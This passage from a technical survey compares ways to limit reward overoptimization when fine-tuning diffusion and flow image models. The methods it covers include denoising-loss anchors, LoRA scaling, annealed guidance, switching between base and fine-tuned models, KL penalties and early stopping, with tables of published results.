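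In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on ImageReward with adjoint matching, and its images were then used to train a second copy with the ordinary denoising loss. The second model's reward stalled well below the first's. If the loss cannot fully transfer a property that is present in every training image, it probably cannot fully preserve one either.

### Where the data give little protection

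The anchor pulls the model toward whatever the dataset contains, including features the reward is meant to change. The base-model images in the lettering experiment had misspelled signs, so the denoising loss trained the model to draw them while the reward trained it not to. Zheng, Wang and colleagues ran DDRL on Z-Image with pictures from a different generator, Qwen-Image-2. The table shows how scores changed when DDRL replaced an ordinary weak KL penalty.

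| Trained on | Training reward | Clarity (CLIP-IQA) | Prompt alignment (DPG) | Perceptual quality (DEQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 → 0.923 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 79.8 → 81.8 | 3.24 → 3.64 |
| PickScore | 0.842 → 0.814 | 0.67 → 0.84 | 82.8 → 82.8 | 3.71 → 3.77 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 → 0.330 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 80.4 → 83.5 | 4.05 → 3.41 |
| Three rewards combined | 1.456 → 1.384 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 85.8 → 85.1 | 3.87 → 3.74 |

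DDRL's training reward was lower in all four cases, and also lower than with a KL penalty 100 times stronger. Clarity improved in three cases, but perceptual quality fell in two, most with HPSv2.1. A conflict between the style HPSv2.1 scores highly and the look of Qwen-Image-2's images could explain the drop, though the experiment used only one dataset.

The denoising loss also constrains the model only at states that noised data can reach, apart from its indirect effect on other states through shared weights. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that a velocity field can have an arbitrarily small error on noised data while its noise-free sampler produces images with almost the lowest possible reward. In their construction, a small early error pushes the trajectory away from the data, where the loss does not count later errors. They call the construction adversarial, but reward training is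 also a search for errors that raise a score, so the worst case is more relevant here than in ordinary training.

If a stochastic sampler has forward KL equal to K, at most a fraction 1 − e^(−K) of its samples can lie outside the support of the data distribution. In practice, this bound is too loose to help. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 latent coordinates, so a rise of only 0.001 in the average squared error per coordinate adds about 16 to the total at each noise level before weighting, and 1 − e^(−16) is practically 1.

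One remedy is to compare finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee et al., 2026) adds a term to each image's reward that depends on the whole group. In one version, the term raises an image's reward for being far from the others in its group and lowers it for being far from the base model's images. If 90 percent of a group are beaches and the base model generates half beaches and half mountains, the term favors the mountains. Images with an artifact unlike anything from the base model lose more reward as the artifact becomes common. On GenEval and OCR, the method raised diversity by up to 29 percent over KL-regularized training at matched reward, with equal or lower drift. It also keeps a velocity penalty for stability.

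The weight of the denoising loss also needs tuning, and the published values are of little help in choosing it. Ye and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 for images, while for video they divided the standardized reward by β = 0.01. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report results for a range of weights.

A large weight on the denoising loss adds noise to the gradient even when the fine-tuned model equals the base model, where an ordinary KL penalty has a gradient of exactly zero. If the base model fits the data, the denoising loss also has a zero gradient there on average, but individual samples do not, because the target ε varies between them even when the prediction is perfect. For standard normal data, the best velocity prediction at t = 0.5 still has an average squared error of 2. Raising the weight strengthens the pull toward the data but also adds noise to every update, which a developer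 can reduce only with larger batches of dataset images.

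## Scaling LoRA weights and interpolating toward the base model

A developer can also hold a model back after training has ended. LoRA scaling multiplies the trained addition to the weights by a factor α between 0 and 1, which gives a model partway between the base and the fine-tuned one:

θ_α = θ_base + α·θ_LoRA

In a single layer, the base model computes W₀x and the fine-tuned model adds BAx, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. Scaling changes the added term to α·BAx. The factor α is applied only once because multiplying both B and A by it would scale the term by α².

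Trying a new α only requires generating enough images to judge the result, whereas each new β requires another training run. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust α themselves, as they now adjust the guidance scale.

Clark and colleagues trace the idea to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman et al., 2022), which introduced WiSE-FT for image classification. Fine-tuning the vision-language network CLIP on one task improved its accuracy on that task but often made it less reliable on unfamiliar images such as sketches. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning kept most of the accuracy gain and most of the original reliability. LoRA scaling is the same average, because (1 − α)·θ_base + α·(θ_base + θ_LoRA) equals θ_base + α·θ_LoRA. Developers can choose α for a classifier using labeled test images, but for an image generator they have to rely on a held-out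 reward or look at the pictures.

### The penalty behind the scaling

Jena and colleagues prove that a scaled model is the exact solution to a penalized training problem, under some assumptions. Let f(θ) be the negative of the average reward, which training minimizes, and let θ* = θ_base + θ_LoRA be the end of the run. Suppose that θ* is a local minimum of f. The gradient there is zero, so close to θ* the loss is approximately quadratic:

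f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction (a factor of ½ is absorbed into it). Now add a penalty for distance from the base weights, measured with the same matrix:

a·(θ − θ_base)ᵀH(θ − θ_base)

At the minimum of the sum, the gradient is zero:

H(θ − θ*) + a·H(θ − θ_base) = 0

This holds when θ = (θ* + a·θ_base)/(1 + a), which equals θ_base + θ_LoRA/(1 + a). The penalized optimum is therefore the scaled model with α = 1/(1 + a). A penalty weight of 1 gives α = 0.5, and a weight of 0.25 gives α = 0.8.

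This is called a Tikhonov, or L2, penalty in the lemma, which would normally mean the squared distance between the weights, but the proof only works if that distance is weighted by the Hessian. Scaling the LoRA weights keeps the same share of the change in every direction, while a plain squared penalty keeps more of it where the reward curves more sharply. For example, with a penalty weight of 1, a plain squared penalty keeps 10/11, or 91 percent, of the change in a direction with curvature 10, but only 0.1/1.1, or 9 percent, in a direction with curvature 0.1.

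In the Hessian form, the curvature and the penalty are both zero in any direction that does not affect the reward, so any value solves the equation. For a reward that ignores most of the image, such as OCR, the lemma's penalty therefore does not protect backgrounds or lighting. Scaling does shrink changes in those directions, so it is a better safeguard than the lemma suggests.

### What changes when training stops partway up

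The lemma also implies that, on the quadratic, scaling the LoRA weights by α loses a fraction (1 − α)² of the total reward gain. The path KL from the base model shrinks roughly as α², because a small LoRA changes the network's predictions in proportion to α and the KL depends on the square of that change.

| α | Reward gain kept, run ended at a peak | Reward gain kept, reward still rising steadily | Path KL kept |
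|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 30% | 9% |

The favorable trade-off in the second column depends on the run having reached a peak. Developers usually end reward training after a fixed number of steps, such as 10,000 for the large runs of Clark and colleagues. The reward is often still rising at that point, so the gradient at θ* is not zero. Moving back along the line toward the base model then lowers the reward immediately, as in the third column.

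The scaled model is also no longer the solution to the penalized problem. When some gradient is left over, the same algebra shrinks the distance from the base to the peak, which the run never reached. If the peak is one unit from the base in each of the same two directions, a run that stops partway may have covered the whole unit in the sharp direction and 0.1 in the gentle one. Scaling by 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.05), but the penalized optimum is (0.5, 0.5). The unscaled run is already close to the solution under a plain squared penalty, (0.91, 0.09), because stopping early acts as shrinkage.

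Even a converged run may not meet the condition. Clark and colleagues trained with weight decay, which pulls the LoRA toward zero at every step, so their runs could converge only where that pull balanced the reward gradient. Also, a converged LoRA run is at a minimum only among low-rank weight changes, while the lemma assumes that all the weights can vary freely.

The lemma also assumes local convexity, which holds to second order at any smooth minimum. The harder requirement is that the quadratic approximation stay accurate all the way back to the base model, where the images, and the reward's response to them, may be very different. The lemma therefore gives a reason to expect scaling to behave like a regularizer, but it does not show how good a regularizer scaling is.

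### Scaling against early stopping and a KL penalty

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and measuring how well the gains carried over to PickScore, which was not used in training. They varied α on one finished model for scaling, evaluated checkpoints from throughout training for early stopping, and trained several models with different coefficients for the KL penalty. LoRA scaling gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2, and they recommend it over the other two.

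The test put the KL penalty at a disadvantage because the penalty covered only the last denoising step, whereas scaling the LoRA weights weakens the fine-tuning at every step. A penalty on the whole trajectory might have performed better.

PickScore is also an imperfect check. Both scorers started from the pre-trained network OpenCLIP-H, so the comparison would not reveal a flaw that both inherited. But the scorers differ substantially, since training a model on PickScore raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. The comparison doesn't measure variety, because PickScore rates one image at a time.

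Jena and colleagues measured variety, and their results depend on the reward. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, they plotted the training reward against distance from the base model, measured by FID, recall and spectral distance. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on models trained on PickScore, but the order reversed on those trained on HPSv2. For the PickScore models, scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL, so its images had an average look close to the base model's but covered less of its range.

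Clark and Jena both trained on HPSv2 but reached opposite conclusions about scaling and KL. Their penalties were similar in practice, because Jena's gradient also flowed only through the last step, whereas their measurements differed much more. A penalty could keep the images close to the base model's, which would look good in Jena's plots, while producing little of the improvement that PickScore measures. The two teams also used different training prompts and sampling steps, so neither result shows which restraint is better in general. A developer who has trained one unpenalized LoRA should still try scaling first, because it takes almost no extra work.

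### Why the early steps matter most for variety

LoRA scaling weakens fine-tuning equally at every noise level. Jena and colleagues call this indiscriminate regularization and argue that the early sampling steps need more regularization than the late ones, because the early steps determine what kind of image the sampler produces.

Their argument starts from a dataset with a finite number of images. Adding noise turns each image into a cloud of possible states, and the centers of the clouds move closer together as the noise grows. Suppose there are only two images, the single numbers +1 and −1. At t = 0.9, the clouds are centered on +0.1 and −0.1, and each has a standard deviation of 0.9. A state at +0.1 came from the +1 image with a probability of 51 percent, so the final image is still almost completely undecided. At t = 0.5, a state at the center of the upper cloud, +0.5, came from +1 with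 a probability of 88 percent. By t = 0.2, the probability for a state at the center of the upper cloud is nearly 100 percent. Jena and colleagues ran a similar two-peak example with 1,000 noise steps. Continued sampling from a noisy state reached both peaks, while sampling from a nearly clean state only refined the sample within its current peak.

Real images separate earlier in sampling than this because they differ in thousands of numbers at once. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents an image as 16,384 numbers. If two images differ by a root mean square of 0.2 per number, they are 25.6 units apart, and their clouds are already 2.8 standard deviations apart at t = 0.9. The sampler therefore determines much of the composition in its first few steps, and a fine-tuned model that steers those steps toward one layout loses variety that later steps can't restore.

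### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues use this to design a sampler that needs no further training. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) runs both models at each step and mixes their predictions:

ε = γ(t)·ε_base + (1 − γ(t))·ε_tuned, with γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)^p

At t = 1 the prediction comes entirely from the base model, and at t = 0 entirely from the fine-tuned model. A larger exponent p keeps the base model's share high for longer. With p = 2, the fine-tuned model's share is 4 percent at t = 0.8, 25 percent at t = 0.5 and 64 percent at t = 0.2. With p = 5, it is only 3 percent at t = 0.5. At any given state, the squared difference from the base prediction is multiplied by the square of that share, so at p = 2 the step KL at t = 0.5 would be about 6 percent of its value under the fine-tuned model alone. Beyler and Bach's heavier KL weights on the early steps have the same purpose,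 but they require a new training run for each setting.

Mixing predictions doubles the number of network calls. Changing the LoRA scale during sampling, with α = (1 − t)^p, would need only one call per step. For a small LoRA, the network's prediction changes almost in proportion to α, so the result would be close to AIG.

Jena and colleagues compared the methods by adding seven values of p from 1 to 5 and a range of LoRA scales to their β sweep. They generated more than 149,600 images for each of the four combinations of model and reward. AIG had the best reward at a given distance from the base model on both models trained on PickScore. Its lead was smaller on the models trained on HPSv2. It also had higher CLIP scores than LoRA scaling on all prompt sets except photographs. Reward training had made the images look like cartoons, and AIG kept more of that style than LoRA scaling did.

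In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. They compared nine images from AIG with p = 2 to nine from the unrestrained DRaFT model and judged which set was more varied, which looked better and which matched the prompt better. The table gives each side's percentage of the votes, and the rest were ties.

| Model and training reward | More varied: AIG vs. DRaFT | Better quality: AIG vs. DRaFT | Closer to prompt: AIG vs. DRaFT |
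|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2 | 77 vs. 3 | 49 vs. 16 | 21 vs. 14 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, PickScore | 77 vs. 7 | 32 vs. 23 | 23 vs. 17 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 80 vs. 7 | 57 vs. 24 | 18 vs. 19 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 87 vs. 3 | 58 vs. 18 | 35 vs. 10 |

The gain in variety is large and consistent. Some participants voted far more often than others, but giving each person equal weight hardly changed the results. AIG was better than no restraint in this study, but participants were not offered LoRA scaling or a KL penalty to compare it with.

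Most votes on prompt matching were ties, which fits a limitation that Jena and colleagues acknowledge. AIG assumes that each image the base model would draw has a high-reward version nearby. This usually holds when the reward mainly changes style, but often fails for rewards on counting or position. If the base model's early steps have laid out two clocks and the prompt asks for three, the fine-tuned model takes over too late to add another.

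### Switching from one model to the other

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) replaces the gradual mixture with a switch, called combined generation. The base model runs the first steps and the fine-tuned model runs the rest, so each step needs only one of them. The paper fine-tunes the whole network instead of a LoRA, so the sampler has to keep two full sets of weights. With a LoRA, it could turn the adapter on partway through.

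Sorokin and colleagues tried nine points for switching between the base and fine-tuned models in a 40-step sampler, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with ReFL. As expected, more fine-tuned steps raised quality and lowered diversity. High quality required the fine-tuned model for about 30 of the 40 steps. They think this is because ReFL generates its training images with the fine-tuned model at every step, so the model learns to make its changes early and changes little at the end, even though the gradient reaches only one late step.

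ImageReFL changes the training to match the sampler. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate level and has the model denoise it from there, so the fine-tuned model doesn't run the early steps. The reward gradient again flows through one step. This alone overfitted badly, so ImageReFL also adds the original denoising loss and makes every fourth update an ordinary ReFL step. The fine-tuned model produced good images when it ran only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last 5 on SDXL.

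The next table gives their results for models trained on HPSv2.1. Diversity is the average distance between DINO features of five images for the same prompt. FID measures distance from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Base model | Method | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
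| SD 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL, combined generation | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| SDXL | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| SDXL | ReFL, combined generation | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
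| SDXL | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

All three restrained versions were much more varied than plain ReFL. On SDXL, combined generation and AIG had the same diversity, but combined generation was clearly better on ImageReward, CLIPScore and FID, although AIG kept a slightly higher training reward. The evidence that ImageReFL improves on combined generation is weaker. On SDXL, its ImageReward was 0.07 higher and its diversity 0.02 lower, so the two methods could be on the same reward-diversity frontier. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, where their diversity was equal, ImageReFL's ImageReward was 0.11 higher.

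With PickScore as the reward, combined generation on SDXL lowered PickScore by 0.26 from 24.71 and raised diversity from 0.122 to 0.217, which is a very good trade for most uses.

Twenty people also compared ImageReFL with plain ReFL, casting 4,800 votes. ImageReFL won on diversity in 69 to 77 percent of comparisons across the four settings, and on prompt matching in 52 to 71 percent. It won on visual appeal in every setting except Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, where its win rate was 46 percent.

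The table reports AIG at one setting, chosen to match ImageReFL's diversity, and a full curve might have narrowed the gap. Guidance may also have contributed to the gap. Combined generation used guidance for the base model but not for the fine-tuned model, because each did best that way.

### Putting the base model last

Some teams working on large flow models use the opposite order, sampling with the fine-tuned model first and the base model for the final steps. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, sampled FLUX this way and found that giving the fine-tuned model 80 percent of the steps worked best. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same order to curb reward hacking, with 30 steps from the fine-tuned model followed by 20 from the base model.

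Late steps add texture, color and fine detail, so using the base model for them can replace the oily or oversaturated surfaces that preference rewards tend to produce. But the fine-tuned model has already set the layout by then, and if it always produces the same one, the base model will only make that layout look more natural. Using the base model first preserves the variety of layouts but keeps the fine-tuned model's surface style.

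Whether to run the base model first or last also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues inject noise and update the policy only inside a window of steps, which slides from the noisy end toward the clean end during training. Keeping the window on the early steps throughout was still competitive, so early changes produced much of the reward gain in their models. Running the base model first would discard those changes. In ImageReFL, the gain comes from the late steps, so running the base model last would remove it.

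### When the line between the models passes through worse images

Averaging weights is riskier than averaging predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Model Merging* (2026) defines the loss barrier between two models with about equal loss as how far the loss rises above the endpoints' average along the straight line between them. A barrier of zero means averaging the weights does not increase the loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), there is often a severe barrier at the midpoint between two independently trained networks, while networks that share an early part of their training are commonly connected by a straight line of low loss.

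A base model and its fine-tuned version share all of the base training, which favors interpolating between their weights. Clark and colleagues show images that change smoothly as α rises from 0 to 1. They also summed LoRAs trained separately on PickScore and HPSv2, each scaled by its own coefficient, and the images again changed smoothly from one style to the other. But these tests used Stable Diffusion, and smooth changes in a few images are weaker evidence than quality scores along the whole interpolation path.

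An intermediate LoRA scale can give worse results than both the base model and the fully fine-tuned one. Suppose fine-tuning a layer introduces a color cast, and a second change, which works only in combination with the first, removes it. At scale α, the cast has size α and the correction has size α², because the correction depends on both changes. The remaining cast, α − α², is zero at α = 0 and α = 1 but 0.25 at α = 0.5.

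Guidance causes a more predictable problem for models fine-tuned to sample without it. Suppose, as before, that fine-tuning teaches the conditional prediction to match the base model's guided prediction at w_0 = 4.5 and leaves the unconditional prediction alone. If the predictions change in proportion to α, sampling at guidance scale w has the same effect as sampling the base model at

w·(1 + 3.5·α)

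| α | Effective scale without guidance (w = 1) | Effective scale at w = 4.5 | Guidance scale needed for an effective 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 1 |

Scaling the LoRA down with guidance off leads back to the unguided base model, which produces poor images, but leaving guidance on gives oversaturated images along most of the interpolation path. Developers who scale the LoRA of a model trained with DiffusionNFT or a similar method therefore have to raise the guidance scale as they lower α. Otherwise, they could wrongly conclude that the weights cannot be interpolated.

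The evidence from larger and newer models is indirect. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT under several reward configurations and averaged the resulting LoRAs. Their final model gained 69 points over the base on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare images blind. This shows that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a large flow model can produce a model that makes good images, but the recipe also included new rewards and detectors for known exploits, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from averaging.

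Averaging LoRAs also moves the model toward the base. If two LoRAs of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√2, or 71 percent, as long as either one. The average of four is half as long, so it is about as far from the base in weight space as one of them scaled to α = 0.5, though in a different direction. A fair test of averaging would compare it with scaling a single LoRA to the same length.

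*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) interpolates between the base and fine-tuned weights of a reward model. To keep interpolation reliable, it first trains only the new score output layer for one epoch, then unfreezes the last nine layers of the language model. Training those layers alongside a random output layer from the start could push their weights out of the region around the base model. An image generator under reward fine-tuning has no new output layer, but too high a learning rate could have the same effect.

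None of these studies measured image quality at weights interpolated between the base and fine-tuned versions of a large flow model. A developer can do this with little compute by generating images from the same starting noises at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, adjusting the guidance scale for each, and scoring them with a held-out reward. If the score at some α is lower than both the base and fine-tuned models' scores, mixing the two models' predictions is the safer way to interpolate, though this requires a second network call per step.

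## Early stopping and choosing a checkpoint

Early stopping limits how far a model can move from the base by limiting the number of updates. The developer ends training before the proxy reward peaks, or goes back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run. This needs no second network and no extra training run. Knowing when to stop is hard because the gold signal needed to decide is missing during training.

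### What stopping early leaves unchanged

In plain gradient descent, each update moves the weights by the step size times the length of the gradient. If the gradient is never longer than G, then after n updates with step size s, the weights are at most n·s·G from those of the base model. Within that limit, the weights move much further in some directions than in others.

Suppose the training loss (the negative of the reward) is quadratic, so that each direction contributes ½·h·u², where u is the distance still to go and h is the curvature. The gradient is h·u, so each update removes a fraction s·h of the remaining distance. After n updates the model has covered this share of the way:

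1 − (1 − s·h)^n

With a step size of 0.1, 50 updates move the model 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent, of the way to the optimum in a steep direction with curvature 1, but only 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent, in a gentle direction with curvature 0.01. Scaling a fully trained model's LoRA update by α = 0.5 keeps half of the change in both directions. In the next table, the optimum is one unit from the base model in each direction.

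| Model | Reward gain | Change in steep direction | Change in gentle direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.505 | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled to α = 0.5 | 0.379 | 50% | 50% |
| Stopped after 7 updates | 0.386 | 52% | 0.7% |
| Stopped after 50 updates | 0.500 | 99.5% | 4.9% |

The scaled model and the one stopped after 7 updates have almost the same reward but are different models. If moving in the gentle direction slowly removes background detail, early stopping avoids nearly all of that loss and scaling keeps half of it. If the damage is in the steep direction, such as saturated colors that the reward model scores highly, both models have about the same amount.

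A KL penalty can act like early stopping or like LoRA scaling, depending on how strongly changes in each direction alter the images. Near the base model, the fine-tuned model covers a fraction h/(h + β·F) of the distance to the reward's optimum in each direction, where h is the reward's curvature, β is the penalty weight, and F measures the effect on the images. Suppose h is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the gentle one. If β·F is 1 in both, the model covers 50 percent of the distance in the steep direction and 1 percent in the gentle one, much like early stopping. If β·F is instead 0.01 in the gentle direction, because changes there alter the images a hundred times less, the model covers 50 percent in both, like LoRA scaling.

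The contrast between steep and gentle directions is probably weaker in real runs, because most teams train with a variant of Adam. This optimizer divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which speeds up movement in gentle directions.

### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this question with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold signal. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then trained a language model against a proxy, using several strengths of KL penalty.

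The gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model didn't depend on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, so Gao and colleagues compared the penalty to early stopping. The proxy score was higher with the penalty at the same divergence, so the penalty had produced different models that the gold model rated alike. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

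Liu and colleagues report the opposite for image models trained with Flow-GRPO. In their learning curves, reward rises more slowly at first with a KL penalty but reaches about the same level. On GenEval, both versions ended at 0.95, but the DeQA quality score was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. A supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports that a KL coefficient of 0.04 substantially slowed Flow-GRPO on text rendering.

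Both results can be right because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. If a penalized run reaches a higher proxy reward at each KL, it reaches any given reward at a lower KL. Beyond the peak of the gold score, lower KL means better quality. Liu and colleagues' unpenalized GenEval and lettering runs were probably beyond that peak, since their held-out scores had fallen below the base model's.

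Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold score shows how large this effect could be. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and a and b as fitted constants,

gold gain = d·(a − b·ln d)

The gain peaks at the distance d where ln d = a/b − 1. If an unpenalized run has gone to twice that distance, it keeps 61 percent of the peak gain. If a penalized run reaches the same proxy reward at 1.5 times the peak distance, it keeps 89 percent.

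In the language-model study, a higher proxy score had no value unless the gold score rose too, whereas an OCR score measures something developers want. A model that scores 0.92 on lettering is therefore better than an early checkpoint that scores 0.80, if their backgrounds are equally intact.

A third difference is clipping. Gao and colleagues note that clipping in their training algorithm limits each update, which slows drift from the starting model even without a KL penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails in Flow-GRPO, where clipping never blocked an update for making a good image too much more likely. Without a KL penalty, image models may therefore drift more freely than language models did.

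Final scores alone can't settle the dispute, because an unpenalized run that kept training after it reached 0.95 may have been better when it first got there. Passaro and colleagues avoid this by evaluating each run at the first checkpoint that reaches a set reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a method that learns from re-noised images weighted by reward, at several KL strengths with three random seeds each. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance to the base model's images for the same prompt.

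| Target | β | Average steps to target | Drift from base | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 157 | 133 | 0.163 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 2 | 143 | 117 | 0.170 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 3 | 187 | 113 | 0.184 |
| OCR 0.96 | 2 | 67 | 219 | 0.128 |
| OCR 0.96 | 4 | 123 | 138 | 0.185 |
| OCR 0.96 | 5 | 137 | 137 | 0.192 |

On lettering, the strength of the penalty made a large difference at equal reward, which wouldn't happen if the penalty only slowed training. The weakest penalty led to much more drift and an ImageReward of 0.55, compared with 1.04 at β = 5 and 1.00 for the base model. On GenEval the differences are smaller, and the gap in diversity between β = 1 and β = 3 is no larger than the variation between seeds. The sweep has no run without a penalty, so it tests only indirectly whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, but the lettering result is hard to reconcile with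 that equivalence.

Evidence from language models also counts against a simple equivalence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a constant penalty of β = 0.06 with a penalty of β = 0.3 whose reference model is replaced every 200 steps. The two should reach about the same proxy reward after five replacements. At step 1,200 their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher for the run that replaced its reference model.

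Training with a KL penalty still requires choosing a stopping point. In Passaro and colleagues' GenEval experiments with β = 4, every seed peaked between steps 170 and 240, and then even the training reward declined.

### How the decline first appears

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues tracked eight existing metrics while training Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, for about 3,000 steps under each of several rewards. The HPS run collapsed soon after step 1,200, so its plots end there. Before the collapse, HPS and the aesthetic score rose while object correctness and agreement with the prompt fell. When the reward was an object detector, detection improved while aesthetic and preference scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

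Diffusion and flow models also tend to lose other qualities as the training reward rises. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on lettering with unpenalized Flow-GRPO, the decline began around the middle of the run. The lettering took up more and more of the image until the scene around it disappeared. By step 480, the OCR score was 0.94, but the average of three held-out rewards was 12 percent below the base model's.

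The training step at which this happens varies between setups. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a different weighting of the denoising steps made lettering improve faster, but the decline also came much earlier. In the training runs of *ReDiF* (2025), which shortens sampling from 50 steps to 5, every semantic reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The curves for an ImageNet model were different, so the paper sets the training length separately for each base model.

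### Signals that can tell a developer to stop

The simplest signal for when to stop is a held-out reward, but it may miss the same flaws as the proxy reward. When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore, the average of their held-out rewards rose to 16 percent above the base model's, but the images had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces for different starting noises. Passaro and colleagues saw the same problem in a run with their weakest penalty. Within 30 steps, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

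A developer can also check whether scores from other reward models diverge from the training reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots these scores against the training reward and treats a fall, or an unusually slow rise, as a sign of overoptimization. Some divergence can be acceptable, though. For example, a model trained to draw countable objects tends to make plainer scenes, which lowers its aesthetic score. Scores that rise together don't guarantee quality either, since Hong and colleagues found the same structural faults when they trained on two rewards together.

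A KL budget stops training at a fixed divergence from the base model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping too early loses less of the gold gain than stopping too late. A model at half the peak distance d, the square root of the KL, keeps 85 percent of the best gold gain, while one at twice the peak distance keeps 61 percent. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d roughly doubles when the number of steps doubles.

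However, the KL budget has to be calibrated for each training method. For a similar amount of optimization, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits language models trained on preference pairs, but changing the training objective to correct for answer length shifted the curve. For image models, the path KL also depends on the sampler's noise.

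Measuring diversity within a prompt reveals collapse that per-image rewards miss, but it takes many images. Passaro and colleagues generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts, or 16,384 images per checkpoint and prompt set. FID to the base model is lowest for the base model itself, so a developer can only set a maximum for it and has to decide how much change to allow. FID to real photographs can have a minimum partway through training, but it may favor a look the developer wants to move away from. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) used FID and visual checks at five checkpoints, from 1,000 to 5,000 updates.

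Artifact detectors target visible faults directly. Hong and colleagues built one by tuning the instructions for a vision-language model on about 200 example images. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of 202 test pairs, more than any existing reward model did. The detector's score didn't rise meaningfully under any of the rewards they trained on. A drop in this score is a reasonable warning sign, but the detector covers only the kinds of fault in its examples and doesn't measure variety.

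Human checks come closest to the gold signal. According to *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, DDPO and AlignProp, which backpropagates through the reward, relied on visual inspection to decide when to stop training, which doesn't scale. Small comparisons are also imprecise. Wang and colleagues used 100 pairs per task, enough to detect a strong preference, but reliably detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 800 pairs. Raters should see several images for each prompt side by side, since they can't judge variety from a single image.

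### Stopping too soon

Wang and colleagues object that early stopping can end training while the model is still learning something useful. Results from Passaro and colleagues support this. A rule that stopped at the first large loss of diversity would have ended the β = 1 runs within 30 steps, but the three seeds needed 100, 160 and 210 steps to reach 0.95 on GenEval. A fixed number of steps wouldn't have worked well either, because the seeds differed so much.

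Temporary dips in reward also make it hard to decide when to stop, because a developer can't tell at the start of a drop whether the reward will recover. In the same runs, the reward fell up to 0.037 below its previous best and always recovered, whereas at β = 4 the decline was permanent.

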